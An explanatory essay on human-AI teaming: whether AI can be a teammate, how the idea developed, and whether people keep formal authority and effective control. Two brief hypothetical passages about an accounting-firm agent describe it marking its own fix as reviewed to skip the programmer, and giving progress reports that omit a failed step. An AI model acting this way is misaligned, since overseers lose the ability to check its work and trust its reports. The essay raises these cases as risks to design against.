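# Human-AI teaming: whether AI can be a teammate, and whether humans stay in charge

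## Background: AI as a tool, AI as a teammate, and human-centred AI

Human-AI teaming is the practice of designing and studying one or more people and one or more AI systems as a team with a common goal. It developed in human factors, the field that fits machines to the people who use them, and differs from the simpler view of a computer as a tool that a person uses for their own ends. Human-centred AI is an approach to designing AI that serves human needs while people keep control and responsibility. Many of its advocates criticise human-AI teaming because they think calling software a teammate misleads the people who work with it and weakens their control over it. Others see no conflict, because a human can lead the team.

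Suppose a programmer at an accounting software firm notices that invoices show the wrong tax. She describes the fault to an AI agent, a system that can carry out a task with many steps (reading files, writing code, running tests) without a person approving each one. She reads the code it returns, tests it and adds it to the product. However capable the agent is, it is a tool here, because she started the work, checked it, and is responsible if customers get wrong bills.

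Now suppose the firm gives the same agent the standing job of handling fault reports. A report comes in at two in the morning, and a fix is waiting for the programmer's review when she wakes up. In the afternoon the agent reviews her code, which she cannot release until the review is done. Work now starts without her, and she and the agent check each other's work. Because the agent writes more code than she can read closely, she may end up only glancing at it. It is also harder to say who is responsible for the wrong bills. The agent isn't, since nobody can sue or dismiss it, but it could be the programmer who approved the fix, the manager who assigned the fault reports to the agent, or perhaps the company that sold it.

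Both arrangements may use the same underlying AI model, but they differ in the role the firm gives it and in who has to wait for whom. The label does not always match the arrangement. A firm may advertise a "teammate" that sits idle until someone types an instruction, or call something a tool when it runs the whole queue. Much of the debate over AI teammates is hard to follow because one side is criticising the label while the other is defending the arrangement.

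### The terms

Unlike a tool, a teammate has its own role and responsibilities in the work. Its work also depends on that of the other members and affects theirs, which team researchers call interdependence. Nancy Cooke, an engineer at Arizona State University who has studied human teams for over thirty years, gave much the same account in ASU News' *AI as teammate*, saying that a teammate has "its own roles and responsibilities" and can be a bad one as well as a good one. Cooke sees little point in building AI to copy what people already do well, and would rather give it roles that complement theirs.

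The usual reference for what counts as a human-AI team is a 2021 report by the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Its chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* adopts an older definition of a human-AI team as at least one person and at least one AI system that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. Read loosely, that would cover almost anyone using almost any AI. The committee tightened the definition by requiring interdependence and some autonomy, which rules out a soldier's map or helmet.

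People often confuse automation with autonomy. Automation means that machines perform or control a process by themselves, as a lift does. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human instruction or approval. According to the National Academies committee, it depends on whom the system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. A soldier who may act only on an order has low autonomy for that action. Space hardware that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects certain conditions has high autonomy for that action, and it needs no AI to do so. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how autonomous the accounting firm's agent is overall, because it may have a lot of autonomy in writing fixes and none in releasing them.

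Human-centred AI is the hardest of these terms to define. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) collects several definitions that barely overlap. In 2019, Riedl wrote that designers of algorithms should remember that people are part of the larger system. Xu's definition of the same year combined ethical design, technology that reflects human intelligence, and the human-factors requirement that people can understand and use the result. Landay wanted AI centred on communities and societies as well as users. The same paper cites a review by Capel and Brereton that sorted research on human-centred AI into four clusters, one of which was "Human Teaming with AI". In that review, at least, teaming is part of human-centred AI rather than an alternative to it.

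Xu (2026) states in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that AI should amplify and empower people and should not harm or replace them. Few teaming researchers would object, but they disagree with critics of teaming about whether an AI teammate can meet this standard.

### From Licklider's "colleague" to human-centred AI

The idea of a computer as a working partner is older than the personal computer. In 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed giving this work to a computer that would respond fast enough to take part in the thinking. He wanted people to think with a computer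 as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

He distinguished this from the machines of his day that merely extended the human arm or eye, and from the large automated systems that kept a few people on to do whatever the engineers had failed to automate. In his symbiosis, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between.

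Two years later, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) set out a programme for raising a person's capacity to understand and solve complex problems. In one example, an architect designs a building on a steep hillside using a computer screen, and initiates every step. He enters the thickness of a floor, asks for a view from the road, and moves the whole structure five feet. When he checks for glare, the computer works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road for half an hour from six in the morning in midsummer. Engelbart, an engineer, analysed the person, equipment, language, methods and training as one system, and wanted to improve the whole system.

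Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the present dispute to these two texts, crediting Licklider with the teammate view and Engelbart with the tool view. This division is easy to remember but too simple. Tong describes Licklider's partnership as "co-equal", whereas Licklider gave the computer a "clearly secondary status" in tasks such as diagnosis and put people in charge of the goals. In the "colleague" passage, he was mostly complaining that machines were too slow and delivered their answer after the battle was over. Engelbart also described the computer in human terms, calling the architect's computer a "clerk".

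Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought machines would eventually overtake the human brain in most of its functions, and he saw symbiosis as an interim period that might last ten years or five hundred.

Military aviation began treating the question as an engineering problem in 1985, when an American programme called the Pilot's Associate started work on an "electronic crewmember" that would share the pilot's mental workload. European programmes pursued similar aims. Taylor and Reising (1995) recall in *The Human-Electronic Crew* that US Air Force representatives presented the idea at two British meetings in April 1987. Both audiences asked similar questions: whether the pilot was always in charge, whether the pilot and the machine were really a team, and why there should be a pilot at all. The exchange led to international workshops in 1988, 1990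 and 1994. At the 1994 workshop, the aircrew had no objection to an electronic crewmember, provided that it never surprised them and that they stayed in command.

Group Captain G. A. Miller of the Royal Air Force, who opened the 1994 meeting, thought it was easy to say why humans should command. He said that computers could not improvise, and that improvisation wins battles. Like Licklider's remark about the early years, this argument rests on what machines cannot do, so it weakens as machines improve. The National Academies committee later argued instead that people are legally and morally responsible for what they do, and that they perform better when they stay engaged in the work. Both reasons can still hold as software improves, although the second is a claim about performance that experiments could overturn.

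NASA produced both vocabularies within a month of each other. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (August 1991), Billings responded to a series of accidents involving cockpit automation. In two of them, at Detroit and Dallas, the crews had apparently not checked the aircraft's configuration before take-off, and the automatic warnings that should have alerted them failed or were out of action. Billings suspected that years of dependable warnings had changed how the pilots behaved. He proposed "human-centered automation", which he defined as automation designed to "work cooperatively with human operators". In the same paragraph he called it a tool, though one that might have some capacity to learn and act independently. *Flight to the Future* (National Research Council, 1997) reported that the idea had attracted considerable interest in human factors.

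*Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 1991) presented case studies of software that helps engineers find and manage faults in spacecraft, with advice on designing it so that people could work with it. The phrase reappeared in *How to make automated systems team players* (2002), which argued that many automated systems perform adequately only because resourceful operators make up for the machines' poor communication. Both works used "team player" to describe automation that cooperates better with people, and neither set out to give machines a higher status.

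In an early experiment, *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested what makes a person feel part of a team with a machine. They had 56 students rank twelve objects by their value for survival in a desert, exchange views with a computer, and then rank the objects again. Some students were told that they belonged to the "blue team" along with the "blue computer", and some were told that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation. The team name had no measurable effect. Students who shared an evaluation with the computer felt more like part of a team, rated its information more highly and moved their final rankings closer to its own, even though the computer presented identical information to everyone. The result supports the view that interdependence makes a team, at least in the eyes of its human members. It should also worry people who hold that view, because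 the students' greater trust had nothing to do with how good the advice was. The experiment was a fifty-minute session with undergraduates and a scripted program, so it cannot settle how people treat an agent they have worked with for a year.

Human-centred AI became a movement around 2020. Stanford University opened its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence on 18 March 2019, led by John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li (Conley, 2019, *Stanford launches new Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*). Wei Xu, a human-factors researcher, proposed his own version of human-centred AI that year. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021), which he co-wrote, compares this period with the 1980s, when personal computers built by experts for experts gave rise to the study of human-computer interaction.

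Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejected the idea of AI as a teammate most sharply. His paper *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued that designers can combine high automation with high human control, and that "computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He explicitly criticised earlier work by Matthew Johnson and colleagues. A year before, *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) had argued that developers should choose and build AI capabilities with teamwork in mind. After Shneiderman's book *Human-Centered AI* came out in 2022, many readers saw "human-centred" and "teaming" as opposing camps, although Billings had used both ideas in one definition.

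### The word "teammate" at work

Companies now use the word "teammate" to sell software. *Teammate or tool?*, an article by Hoffa from Purdue University, reports that Microsoft and the project-management software company Asana have both presented their AI agents as teammates. Alexandra Harris-Watson, a Purdue psychologist who studies the label, suspects that firms use it because they expect better cooperation, but says research has not yet shown this benefit. The people Harris-Watson talks to mostly dislike the idea, often because they fear for their jobs. Some organisations have also begun to discuss AI managers and chief executives, which would rank above human employees.

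Xu and Gao (2024) point out in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming* that the 2023 update to the US national plan for AI research called for more work on teaming, because studying AI systems in isolation tends to miss what they must do among people. Xu and Gao think AI can be a tool and a teammate at once, under a human leader.

The technology has meanwhile moved towards the second of the accounting firm's arrangements. Older software ran only when a person started it. In Xu's comparison, AI systems can start an action themselves, based on what a user is doing or seems to intend, while the human keeps the authority to decide. Whatever the product is called, a firm that buys such a system has to decide who may start work, who checks it and who can stop it.

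### Three questions

The dispute is really three disputes, and a person can answer each without being bound to an answer on the others.

1. Can an AI system be a teammate, in the sense of having a role of its own in work on which others depend?
2. Should designers build AI systems as teammates, and should companies describe them that way?
3. If they do, can people stay in charge?

The National Academies committee judged that AI systems at the time fell well short of being effective teammates, but it wanted designers to aim for that standard. Shneiderman rejects both calling AI a teammate and trying to make it one. Someone else might accept that the accounting firm's agent already has a real role in a team but still object to selling it as a "teammate", because the word leads buyers to expect a colleague's judgement.

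Whether people stay in charge depends on both formal authority and effective control, which are easy to confuse. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, to overrule and to stop the work. Effective control is the practical ability to use that right in time, with enough understanding to use it well. Billings took the pilot's formal authority as given, since aviation law confers it, and focused on what it requires. A commander has to be involved in the operation, cannot be involved without being informed, and must be able to monitor the automation, which has to behave predictably. Miller saw a gap between authority and control in his own service. Young pilots were still in command of the aircraft, but they had learnt to trust the automatic systems, in some cases above their own judgement, and many were unsure how to react if something unexpected happened.

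The programmer at the accounting firm is in a similar position. She can refuse any fix the agent sends her, but her ability to spot one she should refuse depends on how many arrive each morning and how well she still knows the code.

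## What a system must have to count as a team member

The accounting firm's agent has a standing job, and the programmer has to wait for it before she can release her code. Researchers have given two kinds of account of what would make it a member of her team. On the functional account, a member has a role, others depend on it, and it coordinates its work with theirs. The intention-based account requires more, because people who work as a team also intend to work together, feel some commitment to one another and usually stand on a similar footing. On this account, a machine that only does its share of the work is not working jointly with the others.

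### Doing a member's part

The functional account grew out of research on human teams, much of it military. The National Academies committee started from a 1995 definition by Salas, Bowers and Cannon-Bowers, in which a team is two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. Apart from the common goals, the definition requires nothing of a member's mental life. It can also exclude groups of people. If several soldiers report to the same officer but receive separate orders, the committee would not call them a team, because none of them depends on what the others do. Similarly, the soldier's map and helmet don't count as team members because they never adjust to what anyone else does.

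Animals are the committee's main evidence that a team member need not be human, since armed forces have long worked with birds and mammals. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, the rescue effort combined military and police personnel, trained search dogs, and drones whose data people had to process by hand after each flight. A dog on such a team can search differently from a person and use different cues, as long as it does the searching. It also has no say in when the search ends, even if it finds survivors. This fits the committee's view that teammates need not match one another in capability, responsibility or authority.

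The comparison with search dogs shows that a team can have a non-human member, which is all the committee needed it to show, but it doesn't show that software resembles a dog. A search dog wants things, reads its handler's mood, and descends from animals bred to work with people. The comparison won't persuade anyone who counts the dog as a team member for those reasons to count a program as one too. Anyone defending the functional account has to argue that the dog is a team member because it finds survivors.

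How much autonomy a member needs is less clear. The committee asked only for a degree of it. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, require an agent to have some self-government and a role or set of tasks of its own. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, list five elements in O'Neill's definition: a machine with high agency, communication, a way of conveying the machine's intent, shared mental models that develop over time, and interdependence. "Some" self-government and "high" agency are different thresholds, and a thermostat might meet the first. O'Neill had set out to bring order to a field that, according to the slides for O'Neill's *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, had no common criteria for what it studied.

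When Berretta and colleagues reviewed work published from 2021 onwards, they found that almost nobody defined human-AI teaming and that many researchers still used "teaming", "collaboration" and "interaction" as synonyms. They also criticized O'Neill's definition for describing what the machine should contribute but leaving out the team. They define human-AI teaming as a process in which people and partly autonomous AI systems pursue a shared goal while "acting as team members". The members depend on one another, have unique and complementary abilities, and take on roles that adapt as they work. They coordinate, communicate and share their intentions, which requires them to have shared situation awareness, develop shared mental models and trust one another.

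That list describes a good team, but it is a poor test of membership. The phrase "acting as team members" is circular. Bad teams lack trust and shared mental models, but they are still teams, and a surgeon and an anaesthetist who distrust each other are still members of the same one. Requiring unique capabilities would mean that two removal men carrying a piano together are not a team. It makes more sense to treat a role, interdependence and some autonomy as the conditions for being a member, and the rest of the list as conditions for being a good one. Cooke's remark that a teammate can be a bad one depends on this distinction.

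Wynne and Lyons use the term "autonomous agent teammate-likeness" for how far a person perceives a machine as an altruistic, benevolent, interdependent, emotive, communicative and synchronised teammate rather than a tool. The National Academies committee adopted the term in its discussion. A machine can score well without being altruistic, as long as it seems so. A chatty program on which nobody's work depends could therefore score higher than a silent agent that every release depends on. These perceptions help to predict how people will treat a system, but they can't settle whether it is a team member, because a new employee can belong to a team even if everyone ignores them.

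### Klein's requirements for joint work

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) predates all of these definitions and gives the most useful account of what a machine must do once it is on a team. It starts with people and names four requirements for joint activity.

The first requirement is an agreement to work together, often tacit, called the Basic Compact. Each party agrees to support the common effort, even when this sets back its own short-term goals, and to warn the others before dropping out. Drivers on a motorway have such a compact without having met. A driver rushing a passenger to hospital may have good reason to break the usual rules, and turns on the hazard lights to warn the others.

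The second requirement is mutual predictability, because team members need to anticipate one another's actions to plan their own. Skilled teams acquire it by working together for a long time, while organisations with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead. The third is directability, each party's ability to change what the others are doing as conditions change. The fourth is common ground, the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that allow the parties to understand one another's messages. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he telephoned to check. Showing the information to everyone had not been enough to make it common ground.

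Their ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. An agent should be able to tell when its partners are in difficulty, show them what it is doing and about to do, interpret their signals, negotiate over goals, treat plans as provisional, and direct attention to what matters without overloading people with messages. The cautionary examples come from aviation. Flight management systems, which fly much of an airliner's route, often left pilots unsure what the system was doing and why. Automation could also compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. When it reached the limit of what it could correct, it dropped out without the warning the compact requires, and the crew had to take over an aircraft that was already in trouble.

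Two of the challenges conflict with what developers usually want. Klein and colleagues pointed out that an agent which adapts to its user may become harder for that user to predict, so making an agent more intelligent can make coordination worse. They also held every member responsible for limiting the effort of working together, since signalling, monitoring and explaining all take time. An agent that writes excellent code but leaves the programmer with four hours of reading has shifted that effort to her.

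In *Human-AI teams*, Hagemann, Rieth and colleagues (2023) added requirements from research on emergency crews. Members should watch one another's work for mistakes, help without being asked, and turn to the others when they are stuck. The researchers also want decision-making authority to shift between people and machines as the situation changes. That goes well beyond what membership requires, because a team can meet all four of Klein's requirements while one person makes the final decisions throughout, as happens in many good human teams.

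### Why some philosophers ask for more

People on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to one another and rarely collide, but they are not walking together. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, takes this example from his fellow philosopher Margaret Gilbert and argues that these people lack a shared intention, which he builds out of ordinary individual plans.

Suppose two friends share an intention to travel to Boston together. Each intends that they both make the trip, and that they do so partly because the other intends it too, which rules out locking the friend in the boot of the car. They intend their detailed plans to fit together, and each will respond to what the other does on the way. Other things being equal, each will keep the intention only as long as the other does, perhaps because the trip would be no fun alone or because neither can manage the luggage without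 help. All this is largely common knowledge between them. Much of the rest of their cooperation then follows from each friend keeping her own plans consistent. For example, a traveller who knows that her friend can't lift a suitcase has reason to help, because her own plan includes the friend's arrival.

In an earlier article, from 1992, Bratman described "shared cooperative activity" by three features, which Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Commitment to mutual support requires only a readiness to help in some relevant circumstance. Hoffman doubted that anyone can intend another person's actions, but thought that responsiveness, support and plans that fit together were all crucial. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, applied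 the same ideas to the design of autonomous agents. Cila's opening example is a tennis racket with an AI algorithm that helped Novak Djokovic understand his patterns of play. Calling this a "partnership" overstates the racket's role, because it gave Djokovic information about his game but had no plan that he needed to fit in with.

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) raise a different objection in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* They hold that collaboration assumes two agents of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. A machine may have a good deal of freedom in choosing means, but at least one person has always chosen its ends, a relationship they call heteronomy. That person's interests may differ from those of the people who work with the machine. They also argue that AI in the workplace is mainly an extension of capital, and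 that most people's AI "co-workers" will belong to their employer.

### The argument, premise by premise

Taken together, these ideas give an argument that no AI system can be a team member:

1. Members of a team act together, which takes more than adjusting to one another.
2. To act together, they must share an intention to do so.
3. Sharing an intention takes commitment to the joint activity and to one's partners.
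4. Partners must have comparable standing, in that each can choose ends and answer for what it does.
5. AI systems have no intentions or commitments, and other people choose their ends.
6. Therefore an AI system cannot be a member of a team.

Both sides can accept the first premise. There is hardly any doubt that people act together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* notes, and the dispute is over how to explain it. Functional researchers accept that acting together takes more than adjusting to one another, and they say it also takes interdependence in pursuit of a common goal.

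The second premise is stronger than its best-known source supports. Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together and deliberately leaves open whether they are necessary, allowing that other psychological mechanisms might also make acting together possible. Some philosophers defend more minimal accounts, on which it can be enough that the partners' actions aim at a single outcome and that each keeps track of what the other is doing. The usual argument for such accounts is that small children seem to act with others. A three-year-old can help her father carry a tray of cups to the garden, but it seems far-fetched to credit her with an intention about how his intention will bring about the result. Bratman does say that the more complicated contents may be only implicit, which helps his account with adults and perhaps with older children. But if the three-year-old is acting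 with her father, then acting together doesn't always require all of Bratman's conditions.

The third premise conflates two kinds of commitment. One is a disposition to stay with the task and help a struggling partner, and the other is an obligation that the partner is entitled to see met. Bratman argues that people can share an intention without having obligations to one another. In his example, the members of a string quartet insist that they owe one another nothing, yet they can still play beautifully together. Software can have the disposition in a limited sense, since it keeps working on a fault and responds when the programmer asks for help, but nothing suggests that it can have obligations to her. If Bratman is right, however, a team can do without such obligations, at least while things go well.

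The fourth premise is false of real teams. A trainee nurse and a consultant surgeon are on one team but have very different standing, and few employees choose their firm's goals. The search dog would fail this test too. The part about answering for one's actions still holds. A trainee programmer whose code puts the wrong tax on an invoice can explain herself, apologise, learn from it or lose her job. Philosophers dispute whether a designed system could ever be morally responsible, but no workplace holds one responsible now.

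Another reply to the fourth premise is that people expect less of a colleague than of a friend. They mostly want a colleague to behave in certain ways, such as doing the work, keeping them informed and covering for them when they are ill. It matters little whether a colleague privately enjoys their company, whereas someone who only acted like a friend would not be one. By this standard, a machine could come some way towards being a good colleague. But the reply overlooks that people also value colleagues for sharing their position in the firm, and on this point Evans, Robbins and Bryson have the stronger argument. A human colleague can warn the programmer that redundancies are coming or refuse an unreasonable deadline alongside her, but the agent is on the employer's side.

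The fifth premise is partly true. People did choose the agent's ends, even if it sets many smaller goals for itself during a job. Whether it has intentions depends on what an intention is. Bratman identifies intentions by their role in planning: they are partial, prompt further planning about means, rule out incompatible options, and are not readily reconsidered without new information. A software agent that writes a plan for a fix, fills in the steps and discards those that would break another part of the program fits a fair amount of this description. His theory therefore gives more support to the idea that machines have intentions than people who cite it against them tend to assume. Someone who thinks intentions require consciousness will not be persuaded, but that is a further premise that needs its own defence.

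Sceptics sometimes recast the fifth premise as a prediction that people will find robots untrustworthy and refuse to work with them as teammates, because robots have no sense of self and don't model the world as people do. This was a reasonable worry about the robots of the 2000s, but search dogs cast doubt on the general claim. A dog's picture of a collapsed building is surely unlike its handler's, yet the handler trusts it. Experiments can also test the prediction, since it is about how people behave.

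The argument does not prove that no AI system can be a team member, because its second and fourth premises would also exclude small children, junior staff and dogs. It does support the narrower conclusion that present-day AI systems are not peers, because they are not answerable for their work and their ends are not their own. If "teammate" means a peer, then the word should not be applied to software. Evans, Robbins and Bryson go further and suggest that respect for human dignity and transparency may require a sharp line between real peers and false ones. That is mainly an argument about what people should call the machine, and it can be right even if the machine has a genuine role.

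### Four cases

The accounts agree about many machines but differ on a few. The table applies each account to a grammar checker, an aircraft autopilot, a search dog and a software agent with an ongoing job like the one at the accounting firm.

| | Role, interdependence and some autonomy | Shared intention | Comparable standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar checker | No | No | No |
| Autopilot | Borderline | No | No |
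| Search dog | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Software agent | Yes | Disputed | No |

A grammar checker underlines a word without waiting for a command, so it isn't wholly passive. But the writer can ignore it and finish the letter, and no one is counting on it to fulfill a responsibility. If a publisher's system blocked every article until the checker passed it, writers would have to wait for the checker, much as the programmer waits for the agent's review. The checker would still be a tool, because it would have next to no choice in what it does.

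Whether an autopilot counts as a team member depends on which functional definition is used. It has a defined job, it and the crew hand control back and forth, and it makes continuous corrections without approval for each one. That may satisfy the National Academies' test, which requires interdependence and a degree of autonomy, but it doesn't satisfy a definition that requires high agency, since holding a heading leaves little to decide. By Klein and colleagues' requirements, an autopilot that gives no warning of trouble until it disengages is a poor team player, whether or not it counts as a team member. Its designers can improve that by making it report trouble sooner, without giving it more autonomy.

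Accounts of team membership disagree most clearly about the search dog. It has a role the handler can't fill and chooses its own path through the rubble, but it doesn't plan the operation with the handler in Bratman's sense. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science holds that human collaboration differs from cooperation in other species, in part because humans regulate it through norms and morality. A dog that loses interest in the search, for example, hasn't broken a promise. If team members must have comparable standing under such norms, then the rescue team at Surfside consisted only of the people. That view is consistent, but it doesn't fit well with how rescue workers divide up the job.

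On the functional account, the accounting firm's agent is a tool while the programmer gives it one fault at a time, and becomes a member when it gets the standing job. This is odd on intention-based accounts, because moving a program from one queue to another doesn't change what it intends or is committed to. Defenders of the functional account reply that membership has always worked this way. A freelance translator becomes a member when a publisher puts her on the production team, even though her character doesn't change that day.

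Bratman's conditions are still worth applying to the agent because one of them addresses a risk that the functional definition misses. Suppose the agent's goal is to get fixes released quickly, and it finds a way to mark its own work as reviewed. The fix goes out and the common goal is reached, but the agent has bypassed the programmer. This violates Bratman's second condition, under which each party must intend to succeed by way of the other's intention. A firm can build in that condition without deciding whether software has intentions. It can require the programmer's actual approval before a fix counts as finished, and prevent the agent from recording that approval itself.

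### Which requirements current agents meet

Several well-known assessments of AI teammates describe machines that are now obsolete. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the compact that people make with one another. At best, they foresaw an agent that would take part as a young child or a novice might, taking language literally and missing nuance. The National Academies committee's judgement that AI fell "substantially short" of an effective teammate also predates the software agents that firms now use. Both assessments were fair when they appeared, but they are of little use for judging what an agent can do in 2026.

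Directability is the one of Klein's four requirements that current agents come closest to meeting. A programmer can interrupt an agent halfway through a task, tell it in ordinary words to leave the tax tables alone, and see it adjust its work. Klein and colleagues hoped for "policies", rules that would let people limit an agent's behaviour without rewriting its code, and firms now routinely set such rules for what an agent may read, change or release. Agents can also direct people, as when a programmer fixes an error that an agent found while reviewing her code.

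The complaint about language is also out of date. Agents can usually work out what a vaguely worded fault report means, ask when two readings are possible, propose a different approach if the first looks unwise, and revise a plan after a test fails. These abilities meet much of what the ten challenges require for interpreting signals, negotiating goals and treating plans as provisional. But agents work through text, so they cannot detect that the programmer has been awake since five or is approving things without reading them unless something she writes or does on the system shows it.

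Common ground depends heavily on what the firm sets up. An agent may know the code better than the person who wrote it within one task, but from one month to the next it relies on what somebody has kept for it in notes, records or a memory system. A human colleague remembers unaided that the Belgian customers were furious last spring. An agent can know this too, but somebody has to make sure that it has a note of it and that the note is still correct.

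AI agents do less well on predictability. Given the same instruction twice, an agent can produce two quite different fixes, both acceptable. Klein and colleagues warned that adaptable agents might be harder to predict, and greater ability has not removed the problem. A programmer can learn that an agent is usually right about rounding errors, but it is harder for her to learn what it will do the first time it handles a customer with two tax numbers. She can reduce her need to predict by restricting what the agent may do, though it then loses some of the autonomy for which the firm bought it.

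It is least clear whether agents can keep the compact itself. Agents often report that they are stuck or hand a task back. But a fluent progress report may also omit a step that failed, so the programmer believes the work is on course when the agent has in effect abandoned it. A dishonest human colleague does the same and remains a member of the team. On the functional account, then, a current agent with a standing job is a team member that follows directions well but is somewhat unpredictable and can't always be relied on to say when it is in trouble. On the intention-based account, there is also the question of whether the agent has agreed to anything, which no improvement in its behaviour is likely to answer.

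### What experimenters have called a team

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined what kinds of teams researchers have set up in experiments on "human-AI teams". They searched three databases for work up to April 2025 with that phrase in the title or keywords, and narrowed 552 results to 53 papers reporting 54 experiments. They identified five main types of team by classifying the experiments with categories that psychologists use for human teams: how the members depend on one another, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads, and who communicates with whom.

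| Type | Members | How they depend on one another | Leadership | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | One acts, then the other | One member throughout | An AI suggests a label for a picture and a person decides | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more, different roles | All work together at once | Shared | Two people and an AI navigator photograph targets from the air | 11 |
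| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI, different roles | Back and forth | One member throughout | A cooking game in which each can do only some of the steps | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI, same role | Back and forth | Shared | Two players try to score in a video game of football with cars | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more, same role | All work together at once | Shared | A group answers quiz questions and agrees on a reply | 3 |

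The remaining twelve experiments fitted none of these. In 34 of the papers, the team was one person and one AI system. The AI advised somebody in 32 of the 54 experiments and managed somebody in two. People advised in four and managed in twenty. Hughes and Habli describe the usual pattern as a managing human with an advising AI, but by their own count the human managed in well under half of the experiments. In many of the others, participants saw the AI's suggestion and made their own decision, without directing the AI.

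Berretta and colleagues' definition requires that members have unique capabilities and that the AI acts as more than a tool. Hughes and Habli calculate that treating both requirements as strict criteria would exclude 25 of the 54 experiments: all eighteen studies of AI assistants, because the assistants are tools, and the seven studies of the two "equanimity" types, because the members have the same role. Excluding the seven repeats the mistake about the removal men, since members with the same role can still be a team. Excluding the eighteen is harder to dispute. In a typical AI assistant study, the participant could have done the whole task alone and was free to disregard the AI, as a writer can with a grammar checker. By the functional account's own standard, about a third of the experiments on human-AI teams are experiments on tools.

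Some of the labels need careful reading, because one author did all the coding and two of the original categories had to be adapted to fit machines. An experiment counted as a "long-term" team if the task would probably be part of continuing work in real life, even if the participants did it only briefly. Most of the AI assistant studies have that label, but it does not mean that they followed people for months. The search also missed work that uses other names, such as "human-autonomy teaming", a term common in aviation and defence research.

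Even so, the classification makes it hard to defend general claims about what "teaming" does. The field includes both an AI assistant that labels photographs and an AI driver in a football game, which have almost nothing else in common. A person using the photo assistant waits for a suggestion and then decides, while a player and the AI driver chase the same ball and either can take the lead at any moment. If players learn to share the lead with the AI driver, that is no reason to expect better decisions about photographs, where there is no lead to share. Because the tasks differ so much, averaging results across both kinds of study would not accurately describe either kind.

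Few studies in this literature resemble the accounting firm's case. The agent works back and forth with the programmer, in a different role and under her direction, so the case is closest to the six "forced dependency" studies, five of which concern one-off tasks. If the manager who assigned the fault reports stands outside the team and sets its direction, none of the 54 experiments match, because none had an external manager. A firm that wants to know whether its programmer will still catch a bad tax calculation after six months will learn little from the finding that human-AI teams did well on average. It needs studies in which people depended on the machine as the programmer does.

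## The case for designing AI as a tool

Even if the accounting firm's agent counts as a member of the programmer's team, its makers might have done better to build a tool. Shneiderman's case for tools is mostly about what engineers should build. He thinks engineers who set out to build a teammate make a worse product than those who set out to build a very powerful tool, partly because the engineers building teammates have inherited a mistaken idea about control.

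### From one scale to two axes

The idea goes back to 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank listed ten levels of automation. At level 1, the computer offers no help and the person does everything. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it decides and acts without the person. A designer who thinks in terms of this scale can add automation only by reducing the person's control. The Society of Automotive Engineers built the same trade-off into its six levels for self-driving cars.

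Shneiderman repeated this idea in his own textbook before deciding that it misled designers. *Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2021), a set of slides for a National Academies workshop, shows how his view changed. The textbook's first edition, from 1986, was about "balancing" automation and human control, while the sixth, thirty years later, was about "ensuring human control while increasing automation". Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The National Academies committee disagrees with Shneiderman about teammates, but it also thinks people misread the scale when they took it to mean that human and AI control must conflict.

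Shneiderman replaced the scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so a system can be high on both. To show that the designer has a choice, he described four versions of a pain-relief device for hospital patients. The table lists them with his everyday examples.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano. The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents another for several minutes. | Phone camera. The patient squeezes the trigger, software chooses a safe dose, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices. |
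| Low human control | Mousetrap, clock. A drip delivers a fixed amount at regular times. | Airbag, pacemaker. A machine sets the dose using body sensors and the time of day. |

He reserves the top right for complex, poorly understood tasks that vary with the circumstances. An airbag doesn't belong there because it has no time to ask the driver, and neither does a piano, because a pianist wants to play it herself. He also warns against going too far along either axis. Boeing made a flight-control system on the 737 MAX depend on a single sensor, left the system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. At the other extreme, a pilot who could engage reverse thrust in mid-air would have too much control, so aircraft block it until a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground. Xu calls these two kinds of failure over-automation and over-control.

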